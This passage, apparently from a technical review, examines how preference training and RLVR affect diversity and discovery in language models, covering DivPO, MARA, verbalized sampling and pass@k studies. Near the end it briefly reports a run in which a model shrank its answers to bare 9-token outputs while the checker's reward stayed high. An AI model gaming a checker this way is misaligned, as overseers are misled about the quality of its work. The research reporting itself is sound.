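XPO makes an unfamiliar answer more likely in order to learn about it, whereas BSPO makes it less likely because the reward model cannot score it reliably. Both choices make sense because mistakes have different consequences in the two settings. With XPO, a rater sees the answer, so a bad one uses up only a comparison or two. When a fixed reward model is the only source of feedback and scores a bad answer too highly, nobody corrects the error, and training keeps reinforcing the answer. The chat experiments on exploration leave out this danger because they treat the reward model's scores as correct by definition.

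A developer can explore widely when choosing what to show raters and still be cautious when deciding what the chatbot should say. Nan and colleagues' method already partly separates these two jobs, because the explorer looks for uncertain comparisons while the main model changes more slowly.

After exploration produces unfamiliar answers, someone still has to find the good ones. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 unfamiliar answers are better than the standard one, and that a reward model classifies each of the 1,000 correctly 58 per cent of the time. It will approve about 6 of the 10 good answers and about 415 of the 990 others, so only 1.4 per cent of the approved answers will be better than the standard one. At 76 per cent accuracy, the figure would still be only about 3 per cent. A high score is therefore a reason to check an unfamiliar answer, but weak evidence that it is good.

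Asking several reward models may not help much because, as Dai and colleagues point out, they can all overestimate the same unfamiliar answers. The check has to come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Human raters are enough if they can recognise the answer's merit, and otherwise somebody has to try the answer out. Training the reward model on enough of these checks also makes similar answers familiar, so a rule like BSPO's would stop excluding them.

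## Methods that reward or recover rare good answers

A model already produces some good answers without special exploration, but only rarely. For example, advice to check the date on a packet of old beans turns up once in fifty tries. Raters like it when they see it, but a user who asks only once will probably get the standard recipe. Several methods aim to make such answers more common, most by changing the training and one by changing only the request that a user sends to the finished model.

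### Preferring the rarer of two good answers

When a reward model supplies the judgements for DPO, the program usually pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only this choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, goes through these steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and the reward model scores them.
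2. The program puts answers near the top of the range of scores in a good group and answers near the bottom in a poor group. A number ρ sets how much of the range each group covers.
3. The program takes the rarest answer in the good group as the preferred one and the most common answer in the poor group as the rejected one.
4. Ordinary DPO trains the model on that pair.

Suppose the pool contains four answers about beans, and the raters wrongly believe that salt keeps beans hard:

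| Answer | Reward model's score | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Soak overnight, then simmer | 10 | 60% |
| Check the date on the packet | 9 | 2% |
| Simmer without a soak | 3 | 33% |
| Salt the soaking water | 0 | 5% |

With ρ at 30 per cent, scores of 7 or more count as good and scores of 3 or less as poor. Ordinary selection would train the model to prefer soaking over salting. DivPO trains it to prefer the advice about the date over simmering without a soak. If the program keeps building new pairs and the advice about the date becomes more common than soaking, soaking becomes the rarer good answer and DivPO starts to favour it, so neither answer should take over completely.

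The advice about salt can't enter the good group, even when ρ is 50 per cent and the two groups together cover the whole range. DivPO still helps it somewhat, because DivPO rejects the most common poor answer and so doesn't train against the salt advice, as ordinary selection does. DivPO therefore suits unrated answers whose merit the reward model can predict. It can't promote an answer whose merit the reward model doesn't recognise, and it rarely has the chance to promote one that the language model almost never produces. A pool of 100 answers has an 87 per cent chance of including an answer that the language model gives 2 per cent of the time, but only about one chance in 10,000 of including a one-in-a-million answer.

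Lanchantin and colleagues first asked a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The starting model chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. They sampled 10,000 descriptions from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of correctly formatted descriptions. Averaged over the three attributes, this ratio was 24 per cent for the starting model, 9 per cent after online DPO and 54 per cent after online DivPO. The task was an easy case for DivPO because every correctly formatted description earned the same reward, so the method did not have to trade quality for diversity.

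In a second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 per cent, DivPO's lists contained 75 per cent more distinct words than DPO's, but the reward model scored them 6 per cent lower. When the untrained Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's lists contained only 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's.

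### Weighting variety separately

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective instead. The usual KL penalty gives variety and typicality the same weight, β. *Soft preference learning*, their alternative, gives variety a weight of its own, η. Training then maximises

E[r(x,y)] + η · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. The optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/η) · exp(r(x,y)/η) / Z(x)

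which is the ordinary formula when η equals β.

With β at 0.1 and typicality bias α at 0.5, ordinary training raises the starting shares of the three equally good jokes (60, 30 and 10 per cent) to the sixth power, so the model gives the first joke 98.5 per cent of the time. Under the new objective the power is (α + β)/η. Setting η to 0.6 makes it 1, which restores the original shares and exactly cancels the raters' bias, but it also makes quality count for less. An answer one point better than an equally typical rival would be about 22,000 times as likely as that rival under ordinary training, and only about five times as likely with η at 0.6.

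The new optimum is the ordinary one with every probability raised to the power β/η and then rescaled. Rare answers, including unrecognised ones, become less rare but never overtake more common ones. Ordinary training with β at 0.25 reduced the advice about salt from one answer in ten to about one in 27,000. With η at 0.5, it would appear about once in 165 answers, often enough for a rater who knows about salt to come across it. Any nonsense that training had made equally rare would also appear about once in 165 answers.

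Users can already flatten a model's probabilities by raising the *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more likely at each step. But one odd token can make the rest of the answer incoherent. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO-trained model at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor and ended in fragments of computer code. Soft preference learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers, and its stories stayed readable at much stronger settings.

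To test whether this variety helps with hard problems, the researchers trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics benchmarks. They counted a problem as solved if any of its solutions was correct. Ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hard problems in GSM8K, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10 per cent and DPO with a raised temperature by 4 per cent, and it needed 84 tries to match DPO's result with 128. The researchers identified correct solutions with an answer key, and a user without one would have to find a correct solution among the 128.

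### Giving every good answer the same share

GX-Chen and colleagues aim for a model that gives all good answers equally often. Their method, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), starts from a threshold τ that separates good answers from the rest. In each batch of sampled answers, the program finds z, the good answer that the reference model is most likely to give. It leaves rewards below the threshold as they are, and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

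r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

Rarer answers get a larger extra reward, exactly enough to make them as probable as z at the optimum. If the three jokes have equal rewards and β is 0.1, the second joke gains 0.07 points and the third gains 0.18, so all three end up with a third of the probability each. The method ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so a brilliant answer becomes no more likely than one that barely qualifies.

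MARA can make a rare answer common if raters score it above the threshold τ, but it does nothing for an answer they score below τ, however good that answer is. Suppose the reference model gives a novel answer a probability of one in a million, α is 0.5, and τ equals the reward of the standard answer. The raters' bias then lowers the novel answer's reward by 6.9 points. If the novel answer is truly 7.5 points better than the standard one, it still clears the threshold, and MARA raises its share from about one in 2,700 to one in two. If it is truly 5 points better, it falls 1.9 points short of the threshold. MARA also can't help an answer that is never sampled, because it adjusts rewards only for answers that appear in a batch.

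When a model had to choose between 1 and 2, nearly every ordinary run settled on a single number, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues summarise their results as better diversity with no loss of quality, but their chat experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model only partly supports this. A reward model not used in training scored the answers at 1.45 with MARA and the standard KL penalty, and at 1.28 after similar training without MARA. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 4.1 with MARA and 3.9 without it, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. MARA with the forward penalty reached 4.6. MARA did not improve diversity of meaning, measured by comparing the answers' numerical representations, under either penalty.

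### Paying for novelty

DivPO and MARA favour a rare answer only after it has passed a quality test. Ismayilzada and colleagues introduced *creative preference optimisation* (CRPO) in 2025. Its training rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, according to Song (2026) in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.

If a program adds such scores together, novelty can make up for a low mark from the raters. A bonus of 1.5 points for the advice about salt would offset most of the two points it loses, and with β at 0.25 the advice would still appear in about one answer in 70. The bonus can therefore preserve an answer whose value the raters missed, which a quality threshold can't do. But a claim that beans soften faster if the cook stirs clockwise might earn the same bonus, and the total would not show which claim was true. The program also can't reward an answer that the model never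 samples.

The results depend heavily on who or what judges novelty. The model's own probabilities take little computation to use, but they show only what that model rarely writes, which may be common elsewhere, such as in cookbooks. Lanchantin and colleagues compared three ways of judging rarity in their word-list task. Choosing pairs by the model's probabilities gave 35 per cent more distinct words than the starting model, with a higher quality score. Choosing by word counts gave 16 per cent more, and asking a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to pick the most and least diverse answers gave 2 per cent more. Counting distinct words may understate the effect of using the Llama judge, which may have picked answers for their different ideas. When Slocum and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, it rated the content of the answers as less diverse at the highest temperatures, while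 two other measures kept rising.

Human experts know more about what already exists, but they can mistake unfamiliar wording for a new idea. Early reviewers of model-written research ideas scored their novelty about a point higher than reviewers of the finished projects did, so a reward based on the early reviews would have rewarded novelty that the later reviewers did not find. Searching the existing literature would be a better check of novelty than a first impression, but it takes much longer.

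### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias in preference data, propose a remedy called *verbalized sampling*, which requires no training. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five, each with its probability. The user can also ask that every joke have a probability below 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so a request for one joke produces a well-known joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a varied set. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns to the jokes.

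By an automatic measure of meaning, verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the gain seems to have come from the probabilities.

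An experiment with the published checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, suggests that preference training suppressed much of the variety in the model's output but did not remove it. The base model's poems scored 45 per cent for diversity. When the model was asked directly for poems, the score fell to 21 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 11 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 30 per cent.

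Verbalized sampling can therefore recover unrated answers. It can also recover unrecognised answers that training has made rare, since no reward model screens the list. It might produce an answer that direct requests would almost never produce, if the new request makes that answer more likely. The user then has to recognise which answer is good.

A later comparison was less favourable to verbalized sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it against a simple request to list every answer the model could think of. They collected 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions, added up the quality scores of the distinct answers, and divided the sum by the total for 200 distinct, perfect answers. They placed each request either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

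| Request | Llama, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, plain list | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| User's message, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| System prompt, plain list | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities lowered the score when the request was in the user's message and raised it slightly when it was in the system prompt. For both models, asking for a plain list in the user's message worked best. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, asking for probabilities in the user's message generally helped the Llama model a little and hurt GPT-4o.

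The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues asked for all possible answers instead of five and measured quality as well as variety. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models benefit more, while in Liu and colleagues' study GPT-4o lost more than a small Llama model. Asking for many answers looks like the dependable part of the method, while the benefit of adding probabilities varies with the model and the wording.

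The quality of answers falls as a list goes on. In another test, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of everyday requests, using a randomly chosen model for each request. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for lists gave 27.8 distinct answers, with a mean quality of 3.7.

Switching models can help too, since an answer that one model almost never gives may be common in another. When each model gave 50 answers to each everyday request, the best of 18 open models scored 23.8 per cent on the measure that combines variety and quality. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have scored 33.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to make this choice in advance, and it scored 26.3 per cent.

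### Variety without discovery

A varied set of answers may contain nothing new. When a model chooses between 1 and 2, perfect variety means giving each number half the time, and the prompt already names both. Online DivPO produced about 5,200 different names, and similarly large numbers of cities and occupations, but an unusual choice of name is not a discovery. The format check would also have accepted a city that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues report that when a model listed the US states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Matching those frequencies is useful for a survey or a simulation, but it is the wrong standard for discovery because an idea that appears nowhere in the text would count as a deviation.

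Measures that combine variety and quality can also give a high score to a model that produces many mediocre answers. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an OLMo 2 model with only 1 billion parameters scored highest of 23 models. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with a mean quality of 3.0 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers with a mean quality of 5.0. Someone looking for one excellent idea would probably do better with Claude.

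A quality threshold can also exclude good answers, because the scores come from a reward model that learned from old comparisons and may undervalue them. Lowering the threshold admits these answers along with bad ones, and the reward model's scores can't separate the two because both are low. In DivPO's story test, the loosest threshold gave 20 per cent more distinct words than the original model, but the lowest quality score of all the settings. The same reward model chose the pairs and graded the stories, so the result can't show whether it underrated some good ones.

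Song points out that the pool of candidates also limits DivPO. If every candidate is a recipe from an existing cookbook, DivPO will only spread the model's answers more evenly over those recipes.

### Molecules and mathematics questions

Two of these studies tested whether variety is useful for anything besides raising ratings. Zhang and colleagues used different kinds of request to have GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 competition mathematics questions. Another model wrote the solutions, and the researchers trained three small models on each set. Before this training, the small models' accuracy averaged 32.8 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, where a program checked the answers. Average accuracy fell to 30.6 per cent with questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3 per cent with those from plain lists and 36.1 per cent with those from verbalized sampling. It reached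 37.5 per cent with a version of verbalized sampling that asked for further batches within the same conversation. More varied questions were better training data, although an existing model could already write solutions to them.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on drug design, using a *chemical language model*, which generates molecules in written form. No human preferences supplied the reward. Scoring functions rated each molecule on how strongly it should bind to its target and how feasible it would be to make. The researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for this kind of training, and counted the distinct high-scoring molecules that each version found with a fixed number of evaluations:

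| Task and minimum score | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|
| First task, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| First task, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Second task, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Second task, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

These are averages over five runs, and at the stricter minimum on the first task, the runs varied by more than the gap between the methods. MARA also found good molecules with fewer evaluations, but it did not find more kinds of molecule. The number of structurally different groups stayed about the same on the second task and fell from 67 to 59 on the first task at the lower minimum, though this number also varied between runs.

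The scoring functions can give a high score to a molecule that a chemist would have dismissed on sight, so this search was not confined to what people already favour. The scores are predictions, so someone still has to make and test a molecule to find out whether it works.

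## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards instead of raters

A scoring function for molecules only predicts how a molecule will behave, but in games and formal mathematics a program can determine the result exactly. If raters were the only limit on discovery, replacing them with such a program should remove that limit.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go without raters or human games to imitate. It started with the rules and random moves, played against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. It became far stronger than any human player and used strategies new to experts, such as giving up pieces for a lasting advantage in position. Self-play also gave it a steady supply of wins to learn from, because two equally strong players each win about half of their decisive games, even when both are weak.

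AlphaProof, a later system from the same company, is closer to a language model. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then tried to prove further formal statements, and a proof checker accepted or rejected each attempt. AlphaProof therefore needed human mathematics to get started, but didn't rely on anyone's opinion of its proofs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same idea to ordinary language models. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution or passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) observes that RLVR and RLHF differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm. This makes RLVR a useful comparison, since it removes the rater and keeps the pretrained model.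 The comparison is imperfect because RLVR also tends to involve different tasks and often drops the KL penalty.

### One success in many attempts

Researchers usually use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to test whether RLVR adds new abilities. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

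Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is better if they can make 100 attempts and check them all.

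*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

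The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. It also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current RLVR makes correct answers more frequent without adding fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

They also tried adding a weak KL penalty, which left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was as random as the base model's, helped slightly but did not close the gap, so lost randomness is only part of the explanation. The six Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93 per cent of their base model's diversity, but answers can stay varied on average while a rare solution to a hard problem disappears.

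*Distillation*, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model's solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model did not already produce, and a reward of 0 or 1 cannot provide such reasoning.

### Why a checker favours what is already common

Most of these experiments used an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

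A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

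Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

A group of eight attempts gives a training signal 99 per cent of the time if the model solves the problem in half of its attempts, and 15 per cent of the time if it solves it in 2 per cent. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 gives a signal. A signal is most likely when the success rate is one half. Self-play kept AlphaZero's success rate at roughly that level, but nothing similar does so for a language model facing a very hard mathematics problem.

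Correct answers also compete with one another for probability. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) proves that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it was already common, because training is more likely to sample it.

In the earlier example, a common correct answer starts at 15 per cent and a rare one at 1 per cent. If both earn the reward, training keeps their ratio at 15 to 1. But a group of eight sampled answers includes the common one 73 per cent of the time and the rare one only 8 per cent. In the simplified training process that Gai and colleagues analyse, an answer that is never sampled counts as wrong. If training finds only the common answer and β is 0.1, the rare one therefore falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 330,000, even though it is correct and no rater objected to it.

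One remedy gives a bonus for rarity only to correct answers. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k, with gains of up to 6.7 per cent on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. A bonus for all rare answers, right or wrong, improved performance on an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions but hurt performance on ordinary competition problems.

### When training reached new solutions

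*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that most experiments stop too early and cover too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks training still lowered pass@k at large k.

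*ProRL* also periodically resets the reference model to the current model, so the KL penalty no longer keeps training close to the original starting point. If each round reached its optimum with β at 0.25, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply an answer's odds by about 55 after one round and by about 160,000 after three rounds with resets in between.

Longer training can also help with problems that the model never solves. Such a problem gives the model no reward to learn from, but training on easier problems may teach it a step that the hard one needs. Its success rate on the hard problem may then rise from almost zero to 1 per cent, and it can start learning from that problem too. To produce this effect, AlphaProof was trained on altered versions of some very hard competition problems that it had to solve.

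Cai and colleagues supply the missing step from outside. Their method goes through three rounds, each with the same stages:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. Ordinary RLVR follows, on a range of problems chosen to include both hard ones and some that the model can already solve.

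Five models each attempted the same 560 mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

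This result is weaker evidence for RLVR than it looks. The teacher's solutions may have introduced the new reasoning, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more reliable. The experiment didn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the 226 problems might also have been solved with more than 256 attempts, because a model that succeeds in 0.3 per cent of attempts will fail all 256 about 46 per cent of the time.

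Some of the figures are also puzzling. For one model the paper reports 86 unsolved problems, but its own pass rates imply 53. Another model, before training, solved only 15 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, on the first attempt, although other researchers considered it good enough to check solutions to harder problems. Perhaps its answers were cut off or in the wrong format, in which case training could have made solutions the model could already find count as correct without adding new ones.

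Even a strategy that RLVR has clearly taught may not carry over to harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short programs that could produce the same output from several inputs. Given an output, the model had to find two inputs that would produce it. It learned to reason backwards through the program step by step, and solved about 90 per cent of similar problems with programs it had not seen.

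On problems with longer outputs, or with inputs and outputs of different lengths, the model often went back to guessing whole inputs one after another until it ran out of space. It had reasoned backwards in 85 per cent of the easier problems, but in fewer than half of those in the three hardest groups. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent in the hardest group. When half of the training problems instead had exactly one solution, the model used step-by-step reasoning much more often on the harder problems and solved many more of them. The single-solution problems were no harder than the other training problems and were less like the final test. Pang and Wang suggest that having a single solution made each reasoning step more certain.

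A checker rewards any method that gets correct answers on the training problems, whether or not it will generalise. The choice of training problems can therefore determine whether the model learns a method that also works on unfamiliar ones.

### Formatting, openings and a few hundred decisions

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into recurring patterns that people can often interpret. They applied the same autoencoder to the model before and after training to see which patterns had become stronger.

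In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the patterns that grew most were for arithmetic signs, line breaks, new steps and the markers around mathematical expressions. When the researchers artificially strengthened these patterns in the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent. Training had raised it to 17.5 per cent. Regardless of format, the untrained model was right 27.5 per cent of the time and the trained one 30.8 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty. Much of the apparent progress in this short run came from presenting answers in a form that the checker accepted.

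Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which suggests that the reasoning itself improved somewhat.

Du and colleagues also selected 29 school mathematics problems that a second model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model had made only one initial attempt at each problem, always choosing the most likely next token. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the model from before this training, it solved all 29 at least once. It was right in 23.5 per cent of individual attempts, and four attempts were enough to solve 60 per cent of the problems.

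On these 29 problems, training made existing solutions more reliable. This result is weak evidence about harder problems, because the base model was already close to solving these 29. A fairer test of discovery would start with problems that the base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a trained model's choices matter. The researchers had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and at every position they compared its most likely next token with that of its RLVR-trained version. Where the two differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, the solution continued with the trained model's token.

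The base model alone solved 10.0 per cent of the problems on the first attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3 per cent. The combination solved 18.4 per cent, achieving about nine tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2 per cent.

With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. Using only some of the trained model's choices therefore kept most of its accuracy and more of the base model's variety. The combination requires running both models at every step, so Zhang and colleagues use it for diagnosis rather than propose it as a practical method.

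The 4 per cent figure understates how much RLVR changed the reasoning. The combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is roughly 250 choices in each solution, and every choice affects what follows. Similarly, a strong chess player and a weak one may agree on most moves. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out much of a successful solution once something else makes the critical choices, but not that it would have made those choices itself.

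### What pass@k can and can't settle

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, including a lucky guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 23 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts and 64 per cent within 1,024. A language model's guesses are likely to be better than random.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as successful only if the final answer is correct and the reasoning is correct and complete. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR-trained version, using another language model to check the reasoning. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

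They also prove that RLVR can favour sound reasoning even though only the answer is checked. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 per cent of the time. Sound reasoning then earns an above-average reward, so training makes it more common. But the proof applies to reasoning the model already samples, and it doesn't explain how a new method would first appear.

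Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. These samples are small, but lucky guesses don't seem to explain all of the base model's success. Base models also caught up in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

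The stricter measure also has a weakness, because a judge that requires complete reasoning may reject a base model's sound solution for skipping steps. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand, but a preference for well-presented solutions could still have affected the comparison.

Choosing the number of attempts, k, is also difficult because no value marks the boundary of what a model can do. With astronomically many attempts, even a program that typed random characters would produce every correct proof. A small k underrates rare abilities, while a very large k gives the model credit for answers that would take too long to obtain in practice.

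This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a discovery takes ten consecutive steps, and a base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the whole sequence 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already perform every step, but in practice it would never have sampled the complete solution. RLVR can therefore produce a discovery by making existing steps more reliable, even if it never teaches the model a new one.

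### Open problems in mathematics

All of these benchmarks have known answers, so a model that solves one of their problems hasn't found anything new to people. Open problems are a better test. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget.

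Two solutions are enough to refute the claim that trained language models can only return what people have already worked out, provided the proofs are correct and new. Checking a proof shows only that it is correct, so someone also has to search the literature to see whether it is new. A problem can stay on a list of open problems because nobody noticed that an old paper had solved it, and the model may have been trained on that paper. Even a new proof may combine familiar methods, as many human proofs do.

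The failures on the other 66 problems are weaker evidence about what is impossible, because the fixed budget that makes models easier to compare also limits the number and length of their attempts. The two solutions are better read as a minimum, since more attempts or a stronger model could add to them.

The result also does not show which part of the training made the solutions possible. Developers of leading models rarely publish their full training data or the order and size of each stage. Training usually includes pretraining on a great deal of mathematics, imitation of worked solutions, preference training and RLVR. During the test, the model may also write programs, look things up or try many approaches before submitting one. Any of these could have supplied the decisive step.

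To credit RLVR, researchers would need to test the model from before that stage with the same tools, budget and method of choosing which attempt to submit. If the earlier model also solved the two problems, the search and the final check would explain most of the success. If it failed in far more attempts, the case for RLVR would be much stronger. To test the effect of preference training, they would need another pair of models that differed only in that stage. Without these comparisons, one can conclude only that preference training, if it was used, did not remove the ability to find these solutions.

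### The rater's limit and the pretrained model's limit

Rewards from a checker would make the advice to salt the soaking water much more common, whereas mistaken raters would nearly eliminate it. If a machine measures how soft the beans are and gives that advice one point more than the other answers, training with β at 0.25 raises its share from 10 to 86 per cent of answers. The pretrained model is the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to the source of the reward.

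The machine can't do the same for the recipe with an unusual sequence of temperatures, because the model would almost never produce it. This limit comes from the pretrained model and from how widely the model explores during training, so it remains when checkable rewards replace raters.

A checker can also have faults. In one run that Du and colleagues describe, the average answer to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The checker tested only whether answers were correct and in the right format, and the model had learned to output a bare answer. It still wrote normal solutions on other sets of problems.

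Developers can find out which limit matters for a given task by sampling many answers from the base model and testing them independently of the raters. If the samples include good answers that raters mark down, the raters are the limit. If there are no good answers, the limit lies in the pretrained model and the search. This diagnosis needs a trustworthy test, which most requests for advice, plans or stories lack.
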